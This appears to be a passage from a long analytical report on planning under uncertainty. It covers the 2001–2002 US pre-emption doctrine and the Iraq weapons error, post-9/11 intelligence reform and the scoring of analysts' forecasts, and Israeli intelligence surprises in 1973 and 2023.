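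Rumsfeld published the Quadrennial Defense Review on 30 September 2001, nineteen days after the attacks, but it was mostly not a response to them. He wrote in the foreword that his staff had largely completed the review beforehand. Congress's auditors confirmed in a GAO report, also titled *Quadrennial Defense Review* (2002), that a draft existed on the day of the attacks. Officials then added references to the attacks and a note that their implications needed more study. Officials also told the auditors that the first draft had already called for more attention to defending the homeland, but outsiders cannot compare the versions line by line because the Defense Department withheld its papers from before June 2001.

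The idea also predated the draft. Rumsfeld recounts in his book *Rumsfeld's Rules* that in April 2001 he sent President Bush a memo by Lin Wells, a Pentagon official, which went through the twentieth century showing how badly a well-informed official would have guessed what was coming. Since the mid-1990s, several commissions had urged the Pentagon to drop the two-war model.

Rumsfeld wrote that the attacks confirmed the direction he had already chosen and required the Defense Department to move faster. He had some grounds for this, since he had stressed surprise and homeland defence before the attacks. But officials who conclude that a disaster confirmed their plan have less reason to ask what they got wrong.

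The review required the department to do very little. Most study teams received their instructions on 22 June and had to report by 11 July, so some relied on older analysis built around the strategy the review was replacing. GAO counted more than thirty issues that the department deferred to later studies, and found few specific decisions about forces or weapons. Rumsfeld's staff concluded that existing forces could generally carry out the new strategy at moderate risk.

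Capabilities-based planning also sets no obvious limit on the forces a military needs. A requirement based on North Korea's army falls when that army decays, but one based on anything an enemy might do need never fall. Rumsfeld acknowledged part of this problem when he presented the next review to the Senate in 2006. *Rumsfeld Speaks on Process Behind Budget, QDR* (Garamone, 2006) reports that he said no nation could defend against every conceivable attack, so the military should develop a range of capabilities. His argument did not settle how much of each capability to buy.

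### "Even if uncertainty remains"

The main rewrite of US strategy came a year after the attacks. In September 2002 the White House published *The National Security Strategy of the United States of America*, the statement of aims that the law requires from each president. In the covering letter, Bush promised to act against emerging threats "before they are fully formed". He wrote that history would "judge harshly those who saw this coming danger but failed to act", but did not say how it would judge those who acted against a danger that did not exist.

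The argument for anticipatory action has four steps. First, deterrence, or preventing an attack by threatening to retaliate, had worked against cautious Soviet leaders. It would work less well against rulers who gamble with their people's lives, and not at all against terrorists who want to die. Second, international law had long let a state strike first against an imminent attack, which lawyers usually recognised by the visible mobilisation of an army. Third, an enemy who hides a chemical or nuclear weapon gives no such sign, so governments must adapt the idea of imminence. Fourth, the greater the threat, the stronger the case for acting first, "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place of the enemy's attack".

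The last phrase covers only uncertainty about when and where the enemy will attack, and assumes an enemy with the means and the intention. Elsewhere in the same chapter, the White House wrote of "irrefutable proof" that Iraq had sought nuclear and biological weapons at the time of the 1991 Gulf War. The chapter gave no guidance for cases where officials were unsure whether a country still had such weapons, which turned out to be the uncertainty that mattered in Iraq.

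The White House called all this pre-emption. *Pre-emption* is striking first against an enemy who is about to attack, and lawyers broadly accept it. *Prevention* is striking to stop a threat from growing, without evidence of a coming attack. Israel did this when it bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, which was widely condemned internationally. In *The New National Security Strategy and Preemption*, Steinberg, O'Hanlon and Rice (2002) pointed out that the strategy used "pre-emption" to cover prevention as well. They added that the administration failed to distinguish destroying a government's weapons from overthrowing the government, which is much harder to justify and might provoke the use of weapons it was meant to prevent.

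The White House set few binding limits on pre-emption. It promised to proceed deliberately, to use measured force in a just cause, and not to use force in every case. It did not say how probable or how imminent a threat had to be, what evidence would be enough, or which alternatives officials had to try first. It listed three measures to support pre-emption, one of which was better and more integrated intelligence, meant to help officials tell real threats from false ones.

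Steinberg and his co-authors tried to supply the missing criteria. They would have reserved preventive force for cases with a credible risk of large and irreversible harm where other tools had little chance of working. They reported that Condoleezza Rice, Bush's national security adviser, had offered a similar rule in a speech that October, under which officials should exhaust other remedies first and the risks of waiting must far outweigh those of action.

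Vice President Cheney came closest to giving a number. According to the journalist Ron Suskind in *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), Cheney said that if there was a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon, the government must respond as if it were certain. In terms of expected cost, that makes sense if the harm would be more than a hundred times the cost of responding. That could easily be true when the response is questioning some scientists or freezing a bank account. The war in Iraq cost the American government roughly $800 billion directly, so the harm would have to exceed $80 trillion, about seven years of American economic output at the time. Cheney was not talking about Iraq, but a single low threshold cannot suit both kinds of response.

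The doctrine had serious arguments behind it. Nobody could deter the September hijackers by threatening to kill them, and al-Qaeda was looking for nuclear material. A government that waits for proof of a hidden bomb might not get it until the bomb goes off. Condoleezza Rice made this point in September 2002 when she said "we don't want the smoking gun to be a mushroom cloud". Steinberg and his co-authors agreed that preventive strikes on known terrorist groups were relatively uncontroversial, since a group's past attacks and declared aims could substitute for evidence of its next attack. In *Preventive Force in US National Security Strategy*, Steinberg (2005) still judged preventive force legitimate in rare cases.

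Applying the doctrine to governments was much harder to defend. A ruler has a country to lose, and Steinberg and his co-authors noted that Saddam Hussein had not attacked an American ally since the 1991 war. They also thought announcing the doctrine would warn enemies to hide their weapons and give other countries an excuse to act on it themselves, and noted that India's finance minister had already welcomed it.

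### Iraq

The United States, Britain and a few allies invaded Iraq in March 2003. Investigators found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and no active nuclear programme. Intelligence agencies had overstated the evidence on Iraqi weapons, but leaders had also become willing to act on weaker evidence.

In July 2003 Rumsfeld told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the coalition had invaded Iraq not because of dramatic new evidence, but because it saw the existing evidence "in a new light" after 11 September. Condoleezza Rice had written in *Foreign Affairs* in early 2000 that rogue regimes were living on borrowed time and that there need be "no sense of panic about them", because the threat of national obliteration would make their weapons unusable. Two and a half years later she defended a strategy that doubted whether such threats would work. Al-Qaeda's attack had shown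 that terrorists could do great harm, but it gave little evidence of how Saddam Hussein weighed his own survival.

The doctrine does not explain on its own why the United States invaded Iraq, although it made the invasion easier to justify. Congress had already made the removal of Saddam Hussein US policy in 1998. Steinberg and his co-authors, who opposed the doctrine, thought there was a good case for preventing him from acquiring nuclear weapons, and said that existing Security Council resolutions provided enough justification. The administration based much of its legal case on those resolutions. A lower threshold should also have led to alarm about North Korea, which left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Bush did not attack it, presumably because North Korean artillery could reach Seoul.

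United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002. On 7 March 2003 their chief, Hans Blix, told the Security Council that the remaining work would take months, and Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the nuclear inspectors, reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. In the earlier example, with a 20% chance of real danger, waiting was the better choice unless the harm was about 44% likely to happen during the wait. Nobody argued that Iraq was nearly that likely to strike within a few months while inspectors were working there.

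If the chance of real danger is 90% and the losses are the same, waiting has an expected loss of 9 + 81q, against 10 for acting at once. Acting at once becomes the better choice whenever q is above about 1.2%, because there is little left to learn and delay mostly adds risk. The case for war that March therefore needed near-certainty that the weapons existed, even though the strategy had presented uncertainty as a reason to act. In his speech of 17 March, Bush claimed that certainty, saying that the intelligence "leaves no doubt" that Iraq still had some of the most lethal weapons ever devised.

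The example leaves out some drawbacks of waiting. Saddam Hussein had readmitted the inspectors because an army was gathering on his border, and Bush could not keep it there indefinitely. Defenders of the war also point to Libya, which gave up its weapons programmes in December 2003, although other observers credit years of sanctions and negotiation that had begun before the invasion. The example also understates the harm of acting. The war killed almost 4,500 American troops and well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians, and the insurgency that followed surprised the officials who had ordered the invasion.

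### Does embracing uncertainty make planners careless?

The defence analyst Michael Fitzsimmons criticised this emphasis on uncertainty in "The Problem of Uncertainty in Strategic Planning", published in the journal *Survival* in 2006. He accepted that strategists often predict badly, but argued that officials who make uncertainty the central fact of planning stop asking what is likely. Planners then face more possible futures than anyone can study and examine many of them shallowly. Where analysis runs out, leaders rely on their personal beliefs. Fitzsimmons drew on Betts's finding that in a crisis the influence of preconceptions grows with ambiguity, and argued that planners who celebrate uncertainty create the same condition even when there is no crisis. A leader who has no faith in prediction is left with a collection of worst cases and his original opinions, which nobody has made him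 state or defend.

Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld doubted prediction in general, but he did not apply that doubt to the forecast he was about to act on in Iraq. In 2002 he was urging the armed forces to prepare for the unknown and the unexpected. That November he told a radio audience that a war in Iraq might last five days, five weeks or five months, but certainly no longer. American troops stayed until the end of 2011.

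In *Taking uncertainty seriously*, Porter (2016) found a similar mixture in Britain's 2010 defence review, which the government published with a national security strategy called *A Strong Britain in an Age of Uncertainty*. He thinks planners were right to stress uncertainty but were also very confident in Western power and in their own ability to foresee and prevent threats. Ministers finished the review in about five months while cutting the budget, whereas the 1998 review took a year and drew more on outside experts.

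They also made some definite bets. They ranked a conventional attack on a NATO ally in the lowest of three tiers of risk, and scrapped the country's maritime patrol aircraft. Russia seized Crimea in 2014, and in the next review, in November 2015, the government listed the return of threats from states among its main concerns and ordered nine new patrol aircraft. A shortage of money partly explains the original cut, but an official who took uncertainty seriously would have been slower to give up a capability that takes years to rebuild. Porter advises governments to use their power more sparingly, check their assumptions, and train people to react when predictions fail. Danzig's *Driving in the Dark* (2011) makes related proposals.

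Analysts who plan for many futures reply that their approach is still analytical. RAND developed much of the method, and Davis (2012), one of its leading practitioners, has reviewed two decades of that work. Planners test each option against a wide range of scenarios to find where it fails, and prefer one that does tolerably in most of them. For example, if a specialised force would score 90 in the expected war and 15 in any other, while a general-purpose force would score 70 and 60, the specialised force is better on average only if the expected war is more than about 69% likely. Planners therefore need to judge only whether the probability is above or below that figure.

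This is a good answer to the charge that the method is empty, but Fitzsimmons is right that planners still need a judgment of likelihood. If they refuse to make one, the choice goes to whoever has the strongest opinion. The method also depends on leaders using it. Since 2002 the Pentagon has run a joint process for writing scenarios, partly to stop relying on a single pair of wars against Iraq and North Korea. Fitzsimmons, who had worked on the process, assessed it in *Scenario Planning and Strategy in the Pentagon* (2019), published by the Army's Strategic Studies Institute. He found that it helped officials who develop particular weapons but had much less influence on strategy than its founders intended. Rumsfeld and two later defence secretaries did not mention it in their memoirs.

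Leaders still talked about uncertainty. Fitzsimmons quotes General Martin Dempsey, who called the world of 2015 the most unpredictable in his forty years of service, and notes that Dempsey's successor looked back to the end of the Second World War for a comparison. Such statements may be sincere, but they do not help anyone decide what to prepare for.

### What later presidents kept

Bush's second strategy, in March 2006, repeated the phrase about acting "even if uncertainty remains" and said the place of pre-emption "remains the same". By then investigators had established that the estimates of Iraqi stockpiles were wrong, and the White House admitted it. It promised better intelligence but said some uncertainty about hidden programmes would always remain. It blamed the war on Saddam Hussein's "refusal to remove the ambiguity that he created". By that reasoning, a suspected country must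 prove its innocence and is partly to blame if the suspicion turns out to be false. The White House said it strongly preferred to deal with weapons programmes through diplomacy, but it again set no standard of evidence for pre-emption.

Barack Obama's first strategy, published in May 2010, dropped the passage on pre-emption. It committed officials to exhausting other options before war whenever they could, and to weighing the costs and risks of acting against those of not acting. Obama kept the right to use force alone if necessary. Two of the doctrine's early critics held senior posts by then, Steinberg as deputy secretary of state and Susan Rice as ambassador to the United Nations.

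The stretched idea of imminence survived in a Justice Department paper, leaked in 2013, on when the government could lawfully kill an American citizen abroad who was a senior leader of al-Qaeda. The paper required an imminent threat, but its definition of imminence did not require clear evidence of a specific attack in the immediate future. It applied to a far narrower group than the 2002 strategy, and to the kind of enemy against whom the argument for prevention had always been strongest.

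The strategy that Donald Trump's administration published in early December 2025 states a "predisposition to non-interventionism" that should set "a high bar" for justified intervention, and it contains no general doctrine of striking first under uncertainty. Yet it cites as a success the American bombing of three Iranian nuclear sites that June. In March the director of national intelligence had told Congress that the agencies still judged that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon, although it had enriched uranium to a level close to weapons grade. The strike was preventive by the definitions of 2002. It is harder to settle whether this was a false alarm than it was in Iraq, because Iran certainly had the enriched uranium and the dispute is over what its leaders meant to do with it.

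## US intelligence reform after 11 September and the Iraq weapons error

The 2002 strategy promised better intelligence, so that officials could tell real threats from false ones. Reviewers had been asking for much the same thing for a decade. The political scientist Zegart (2007) followed up every unclassified proposal made between 1991 and 2001 for reforming American intelligence, as she describes in *9/11*, a blog post about her book *Spying Blind*. Twelve studies by commissions, government offices and think tanks contained 340 recommendations. Officials did nothing about 268 of them (79%) and fully carried out 35, most of which only called for more study.

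Zegart uses the count to answer critics who accuse her of hindsight. Of the 340 recommendations, 84% dealt with four weaknesses that the 9/11 Commission later identified too: poor sharing of information, agencies that did not work as a team, badly set priorities, and too little human spying. So people had diagnosed the problems in advance. It is less clear that carrying out the recommendations would have stopped the attacks, since almost any review of a large bureaucracy recommends more sharing and clearer priorities. She also does not compare intelligence with other parts of government, where most recommendations may go unimplemented too.

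One case does suggest that sharing intelligence mattered. In a talk that the Wilson Center reported in *Book Launch--Spying Blind*, Zegart said the CIA had watched al-Qaeda members meet in Malaysia in January 2000 and learned that one of them, Khalid al-Mihdhar, had a multiple-entry US visa. The CIA told other agencies about him only nineteen days before he and four others hijacked the airliner that hit the Pentagon. CIA officers had not thought it was their job to put suspected terrorists on watchlists.

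### One law for two opposite errors

US intelligence agencies missed the September 2001 plot and then, in an October 2002 estimate, wrongly judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Changing how much evidence the agencies required before reporting a threat could not have fixed both errors. Congress instead tried to make them better at telling real threats from false ones, by reorganising the agencies and regulating how analysts work.

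In December 2004, Congress passed the *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act*, which created a Director of National Intelligence, separate from the head of the CIA (Best, 2010, *Intelligence Issues for Congress*). The new director's office is known as ODNI. Until then, the head of the CIA had also been supposed to coordinate the other agencies, but *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* (Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman, 2018) reports that he controlled only about 15% of the intelligence budget.

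The new director's powers were also limited. In a 2024 special issue of the CIA's *Studies in Intelligence* for the law's twentieth anniversary, former directors recall having broad responsibilities but ambiguous authority over budgets and staff. Congress had barred them from overriding cabinet secretaries. They relied heavily on their closeness to the president and good relations with agency heads.

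Congress gave the director 180 days to appoint people to three jobs related to intelligence analysis. One was to make sure agencies conducted "alternative analysis", in which someone challenges a report's conclusions, though only "as appropriate". (Israel had given this job to a permanent office after 1973.) Another was to review finished reports regularly, and the third was to hear analysts' complaints about bias or political pressure. The reviewers were supposed to check whether a report used all available sources, described their reliability, expressed uncertainty properly and separated evidence from assumptions. The list did not include checking whether the judgments came true.

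The agencies meanwhile trained their staff in *structured analytic techniques*, step-by-step procedures meant to protect analysts from their own biases. The best known is Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, devised by CIA veteran Richards Heuer. The analyst lists the possible explanations across the top of a grid and the evidence down the side, marks whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each explanation, and favours the explanation with the least evidence against it.

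Iraq's attempt to buy aluminium tubes in 2001 shows how this could help. Most agencies thought the tubes were for centrifuges, which enrich uranium, while experts at the Energy Department thought they were for artillery rockets. Iraq's secrecy about the purchase fits both explanations, so it should not count for either. But the tubes matched the dimensions of a rocket Iraq already made, which fits the rocket explanation much better. Investigators concluded after the invasion that the tubes were for rockets.

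### Grading the reports

In 2007 ODNI turned the law's general wishes into Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets nine standards for analysts' reports. In the revised version, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), analysts must:

1. describe the quality and credibility of their sources;
2. express and explain their uncertainty;
3. separate evidence from assumptions and judgments;
4. consider alternative explanations;
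5. address what matters to the reader;
6. argue clearly and logically;
7. explain how a judgment has changed, or why it has not;
8. make accurate judgments;
9. use visual material where it helps.

The second standard includes a probability scale, on which analysts must use "likely" to mean 55–80% and "very likely" to mean 80–95%. McClelland had found that analysts mostly ignored an earlier scale and wrote "could". ODNI also told analysts, under the eighth standard, not to avoid difficult judgments "in order to minimize the risk of being wrong", as they had learned to do after years of blame.

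Riehle (2025), a former counterintelligence analyst, explains how the grading works in *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?* Every year a group within ODNI draws a random sample of reports from across the agencies. Two graders separately score each report from 0 (poor) to 3 (excellent) on each standard, then discuss their scores and agree on one. A third grader reviews the result, and the group sends a summary to Congress. The graders leave out the eighth standard, accuracy, because it is so hard to determine.

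Reliable grading also depends on the training and number of raters. Marcoci and his co-authors ran two experiments in which people used the directive to rate written answers to reasoning problems. Brief training made the raters agree more with one another and with experts. In a related study, described in the journal editorial *Judgment and Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, single raters were unreliable, and at least three were needed for a dependable score. ODNI's system roughly meets that requirement, but the Defense Intelligence Agency, which also grades its own reports, uses two. Riehle revived a neglected grading programme when he oversaw counterintelligence analysis at the Defense Department in 2011–2012, but it lapsed soon after he left.

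The grades measure something useful. The 2002 estimate on Iraq would have lost marks for its sources, since one of the most important was an unreliable defector code-named Curveball. But a report can earn top marks on the other eight standards and still be wrong. In 2010 a senior official at the Defense Intelligence Agency reported steady improvement in the agency's scores. Scores would also rise if analysts had only learned to write what graders look for, and several of the critics Riehle cites worry about this.

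### The few attempts to count right answers

In 1951 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee reviewed 36 assessments of Communist intentions that it had written since 1947. It judged 25 correct, 3 wrong and 8 not yet proved wrong. All three errors concerned China, which the British knew much less about than they did the Soviet Union. According to Riehle, the reviewers also conceded that the committee had completely missed the Berlin Blockade of 1948 and North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950. Those were the most important errors, but the tally omits them because the committee had not forecast either event. The reviewers also admitted that the committee had worded some judgments so equivocally that they were hard to prove wrong.

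The Korean War also prompted the American attempt. Between 1955 and 1962 the CIA's Office of National Estimates produced nearly 150 "validity studies", usually six months to a year after the original estimate. Most concluded that the main judgments had held up. A 1958 study of the estimates on the Soviet Union found three serious failures, including the failure to give any hint of the 1956 upheavals in Eastern Europe. It attributed the worst errors to analysts' resistance to the idea that the Soviet bloc would change.

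The office never produced an overall score. Abbot Smith, its deputy head, tried to calculate one but wrote in *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates* that "it proved to be impossible". There were about 25,000 judgments, many of them conditional and many too easy to be worth counting. Sometimes an estimate had changed American policy, which then changed the outcome. Another attempt in the 1970s kept a running score for a year, but half of the forecast events never resolved either way.

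Later figures are hard to interpret for similar reasons. Lowenthal and Marks (2015), in *Is U.S. Intelligence Analysis as Good as It Gets?*, report that in 2003 Richard Kerr, a former deputy director of central intelligence, reviewed the agencies' history and found that they called events correctly about three times in four. Whether that is a good record depends on how hard the calls were. In a 2016 report on the Office of Naval Intelligence, ODNI's graders found that 87% of forecasts from the agencies as a whole tested accurate, against about 56% of those from the naval office. They also rated 45% of judgments unclear.

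The best study, *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014), examined reports that 15 analysts of the Middle East and Africa wrote for the Canadian government between March 2005 and December 2011. The analysts gave most forecasts a numerical probability in their internal drafts, but not in the finished reports. Two outside experts then determined what had happened.

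The reports contained 2,315 unconditional forecasts. About 16% used words like "could" or "might" that were too vague to convert to a number. Of the rest, about a fifth were too imprecise for the experts to say clearly whether the event had occurred. That left 1,562 forecasts, about two-thirds of the total. After a few more exclusions, Mandel and Barnes analysed 1,514 of them, and 94% were on the right side of 50%.

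They also measured discrimination directly, as the chance that an event that happened had received a higher probability than one that did not, and found it was 94%. In the bell-curve model from the start of this report, that corresponds to a d′ of about 2.2, slightly better than the improved institution in the table. Vagueness alone does not explain the good result, because treating all the vague forecasts as fifty-fifty guesses raised the average squared error only from 0.074 to 0.097, while guessing 50% every time would score 0.25.

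The analysts were also underconfident, meaning their probabilities were closer to 50% than their accuracy justified. Events they called 75% likely happened roughly 90% of the time, and those they called 25% likely happened roughly 10% of the time. Their underconfidence was greater on difficult questions and on those that mattered more to policy. Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, found underconfidence again in a larger set of 3,622 forecasts, though they could score only 2,013 of them.

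Tetlock and Mellers (2014) welcomed the 2014 study in their published comment, *Judging political judgment*, but doubted that its questions were hard. Some 96% of the forecasts looked less than a year ahead, and the experts rated their difficulty with hindsight. The scoring also counts every error equally, so the Foreign Office man who missed only the two world wars would have scored near the top. The Canadian forecasts mostly concerned fairly ordinary events, whereas the surprises that lead to new laws are rare. The study still shows that an agency can score its forecasts at modest cost, which American officials had long treated as nearly impossible.

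### Warnings against overconfidence

American intelligence training covers overconfidence at length and underconfidence hardly at all. The psychologists Mandel and Tetlock argued in 2018 that the agencies should test their remedies scientifically, because a remedy can make judgment worse. A warning against overconfidence helps analysts who are too sure of themselves, but it makes those who are already too cautious, as the Canadians were, even more cautious. Mandel and Tetlock expect such warnings mostly to produce a threshold shift, in which analysts learn to write "likely" where the evidence supports "almost certain".

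This kind of hedging can mislead a government into acting as well as into waiting. If a precaution costs 20 and would prevent a harm of 100, it is worth taking when the danger is more than 20% likely. If analysts say 25% but such events happen 10% of the time, the government pays for a precaution it should have skipped. A minister who needs 80% before ordering an evacuation would wait if analysts reported 75% when the true figure was about 90%.

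Their other main target was the structured techniques. Heuer had doubted that his method needed experimental testing, since it seemed common sense that listing several hypotheses would help. But his grid relies heavily on the analyst's judgment, including about what "consistent" means. One analyst may take it to mean that the evidence is likely if the hypothesis is true, and another that the hypothesis is likely given the evidence. These probabilities can be very different, so two analysts with the same facts can fill in different grids.

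In an experiment that Mandel and Tetlock cite, analysts trained in the method and told to use it on a probability problem gave less coherent answers than untrained colleagues from the same cohort. They were more likely to give an event a different total probability when it was split into parts. For instance, a person might give a government a 40% chance of falling, then give a coup 30% and an election defeat 30%, although these are only two of the ways it could fall. *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* describes other experiments in which British analysts showed little of the confirmation bias that the method is meant to correct, and sometimes reasoned in more sophisticated ways than it prescribes.

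This is decent evidence that the agencies adopted a method without knowing whether it worked. It does not show that the American reforms made American forecasts worse, because the experiments used artificial problems and the underconfident Canadians were not working under Directive 203. Mandel and Tetlock also suggest cheaper remedies that have done well in tests, such as averaging several analysts' estimates and correcting for errors found in an agency's record.

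### What the reforms may have achieved

Defenders of the reforms usually point to clearer reports rather than better forecasts. Readers can now see how good the sources are and tell evidence from assumption. Marcoci and his co-authors cite the historian Richard Immerman, who called some of the changes revolutionary, and interviews in which intelligence officials, especially younger ones, were generally positive about the directive. The claim that reports have improved is plausible, but the support for it comes mostly from insiders. The CIA's anniversary issue contains no articles by critics, as its editors acknowledge. Clearer wording also has some value for accuracy, because an agency cannot score a vague forecast.

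Lowenthal and Marks, both former CIA officials, think that standards written into law have no effect on analysts and that American analysis may already be about as good as it can get. The second claim would be easier to accept if the agencies published a record of their accuracy. Michael Morell, a former acting director of the CIA, has said that the agency tracks how its judgments hold up and that the numbers are very high, but they are not public.

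Defenders can also point to the many terrorist attacks that agencies have helped to stop since 2001. Such successes are hard to count because a warning that works can look like a false alarm. Riehle quotes an Estonian commander who told his intelligence chief that "failure is written into your job description". Locked cockpit doors, more alert passengers and the war against al-Qaeda also made a repeat of September 2001 less likely, so nobody can say how much the new law contributed.

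An early test of the reforms came on 25 December 2009, when Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, a young Nigerian, tried to blow up an airliner approaching Detroit with a bomb that failed to explode properly. His father had warned the American embassy in Nigeria about him the month before. The National Counterterrorism Center, which Congress had written into the 2004 law to bring such information together, had his name in its database, but nobody connected it with other reports of a plot in Yemen or put him on the no-fly list. The information had at least reached the right organization, which was an improvement on 2001. Afterwards officials lowered the standard of evidence for the no-fly list, and it roughly doubled in a year, to about 21,000 names by early 2012. This was a threshold shift, and the public cannot know how many of the people added were dangerous.

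The reforms also did little about the people who read the reports. In October 1990 the agencies correctly predicted that Yugoslavia would break apart within about a year and that serious ethnic violence would follow. Riehle thinks the estimate would have scored well on most of the later standards, but it had almost no effect on policy. Senior officials were preoccupied with the Soviet Union, and two of them considered themselves experts on Yugoslavia and did not want to believe the prediction.

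The only American intelligence official who had met Curveball raised doubts about his credibility before the invasion of Iraq. According to Marcoci and colleagues, a CIA manager replied that "this war's going to happen regardless" of what Curveball had said. Directive 203 would have required analysts to describe those doubts in their reports, but the 2004 law would not have required the president to act on them.

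## Israel from 1973 to 2023: reforms against surprise, and a second surprise

Israel carried out a more ambitious reform thirty years before the American law of 2004, after Egypt and Syria surprised it with a joint attack in October 1973. The government set up several staffs to assess intelligence instead of one, and a permanent office in military intelligence to argue against whatever the analysts believed. These reforms had been in place for about fifty years when Hamas, the Islamist group that governed the Gaza Strip, broke through the border on 7 October 2023, killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostages. The attack again surprised the Israeli army.

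### The "conception" of 1973

Israel had captured Sinai from Egypt and the Golan Heights from Syria in 1967, and it held both with a small regular army. Most of Israel's soldiers were reservists, who needed about 48 hours to mobilise. Major General Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence (Aman), assured the army that he could warn it in time to mobilise them, and the army built its defence plans on his promise. The Agranat Commission (1974), a state inquiry led by the president of the Supreme Court, found no grounds for such an absolute promise.

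The commission put much of the blame on a belief known as "the conception", which held that Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to attack Israel's main airfields, and that Syria would not go to war without Egypt. The belief about Egypt was sound at first, because it rested on good secret sources close to President Anwar Sadat. But late in 1972 Sadat decided to fight a limited war without the aircraft, by crossing the Suez Canal and staying under the cover of anti-aircraft missiles. Aman kept the conception, and because its analysts were sure that Egypt would stay out, they also interpreted Syria's tank buildup near the Golan as defensive, however large it grew.

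A false alarm that spring made matters worse. Agents reported that Egypt would attack in May. Zeira thought war unlikely, but the chief of staff, David Elazar, took the reports more seriously and put the army on a heightened alert, code-named Blue-White, which lasted until August and cost tens of millions of Israeli pounds. Egypt did not attack, so Zeira looked right and Elazar had less standing to overrule him in the autumn. But one false alarm was little reason to dismiss the next warning. Even if one in three reports of that quality preceded a real attack, the first would probably be a false alarm. Historians still disagree about whether Sadat was bluffing in May or had meant to attack and postponed it.

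In late September King Hussein of Jordan secretly warned Prime Minister Golda Meir that Syrian forces were ready for war. In early October a junior intelligence officer in the south, Lieutenant Benjamin Siman-Tov, wrote that a large Egyptian exercise might be a cover for an attack, but his superior did not pass on his reports. According to the commission, Aman's researchers received many other warnings and explained them away. On 5 October they still gave war a "low probability". Although Zeira was waiting for clarity, he had also held back from the extra measures most likely to bring in important information.

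At about 4:30 on the morning of 6 October, after new intelligence arrived, Zeira reported that war would begin at 18:00. It began at 14:00, so the army had nine and a half hours for preparations that normally took two days. More than 2,600 Israeli soldiers died in the war. The Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, had held a different view beforehand, but its officials were not included in the defence minister's main discussions, according to an article published by the Institute for National Security Studies (INSS) in Tel Aviv.

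The commission criticised the army as well as the analysts. It held that Elazar should have called up some reservists a week earlier because of the size of the enemy forces alone, and many more by 5 October, even if the enemy's intentions were still unclear. The army also had no detailed plan for regular troops to hold both fronts alone if Zeira was wrong, which is partly why his mistake did so much damage.

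### What the commission changed

The commission published its first report on 1 April 1974, less than five months after the government ordered the inquiry. It called for the removal of Zeira, Elazar and Aman's head of research, Arye Shalev. It did not blame the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, because he had followed his generals' advice. Many Israelis thought this unfair, and Meir soon resigned in what the Israel State Archives' *Golda Meir's Government and the Agranat Report, April 1974* calls a political "earthquake".

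The commission also objected that only Aman assessed intelligence for the government. According to Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Whatever Happened to Alternative Views in Intelligence Analysis?*, it mainly wanted the Mossad and the Foreign Ministry to do their own analysis, and the prime minister to have an intelligence adviser. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Revisionist View of the Intelligence Failure of the Yom Kippur War* describes how Yigael Yadin, a member of the commission, had proposed research staffs for the Mossad and the Foreign Ministry about ten years before, and nobody had acted on it. Yadin may well have been right, but his plan would not obviously have prevented the surprise, because some of the best evidence for the conception had come from the Mossad's own sources, and a second staff reading the same reports might have believed it too.

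The best-known result was the office within Aman that Israelis call *Ipcha Mistabra*. The name is an Aramaic phrase from the Talmud meaning roughly "the opposite is more likely". Its staff examine the research division's assessments and write the case against them. American agencies also tried to start a devil's advocate programme after the war, but Marchio (2023), in *Analytical Tradecraft*, describes that effort as largely unknown today.

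David Sternberg, David Siman-Tov and Doron Matza published a Hebrew history of the Israeli office in 2023, some months before the Hamas attack. Kobi Michael reviewed it in INSS's *Intelligence Supervision* (2024). The office's influence rose and fell with how much the head of Aman trusted the person running it. Critics who attack colleagues' work every week lose their goodwill, and then their invitations to the meetings where people form the assessments. Analysts often wrote so vaguely that the office struggled to find a claim to oppose. Attempts to copy the office in the Mossad and the Shin Bet, the domestic security service, did poorly.

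The three historians think the office should be judged by whether it stimulates competition between interpretations, not by whether its own assessments come true. That is a reasonable aim, but it provides no numerical measure of success. The historical record is also hard to interpret. Aman was surprised in 2006, when Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia, hit an Israeli warship with a cruise missile, and again by the Arab uprisings of 2011. There were also false alarms. When Sadat offered to visit Jerusalem in 1977, the chief of staff warned publicly that it might be a trick to cover an attack. In 2003 the authorities told Israelis to open their gas mask kits in case Iraq fired chemical weapons that it turned out not to have, and the Knesset Foreign Affairs and Defence Committee's *The Committee of Enquiry into the Intelligence System* (2004) followed. These false alarms are consistent with an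 establishment that had come to fear misses more, but a few famous cases cannot show whether it became better at telling real threats from false ones. Nor can the long absence of another war like 1973, because Egypt made peace in 1979.

### 7 October 2023

After eleven days of fighting in May 2021, the army believed that Hamas had suffered badly and would avoid a major war. In February 2025 the army released a summary of its own inquiries. Michigan Public's *Israeli military cites 'fundamental misunderstanding' of Hamas ahead of Oct. 7 attack* (2025) reports that officers had assumed Hamas was "neither interested nor preparing for a large-scale war" and cared more about governing Gaza, a belief Hamas had encouraged.

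The army had Hamas's plan of attack in advance. JNS, a news agency, reports that Hamas had been working since 2016 on ways to defeat the division guarding Gaza, and that Aman obtained the plans, which it called "Jericho Wall", in 2022 and dismissed them as unrealistic. According to Ynet, a meeting of the General Staff in July 2022 ordered preparations based on the plan, but none followed. *Israel's army admits failures in staving off Oct. 7, 2023, Hamas attack*, an Associated Press story carried by Class FM, reports that planners expected Hamas to cross the border at no more than eight points, but it had more than sixty routes.

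A study by the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research centre, found that Aman had long-range and short-range warning, and that many junior analysts and border sentries had given warnings. The sentries, mostly young women conscripts who watch the border through cameras, reported Hamas training and activity near the fence. In July 2023 a sergeant in Unit 8200, Aman's signals intelligence branch, warned that Hamas had rehearsed a raid that closely matched the plan. An officer in the Gaza Division replied that the scenario was imaginary. According to Israeli news reports, the head of the devil's advocate office also warned in writing, in the weeks before the attack, that Hamas might soon start a confrontation.

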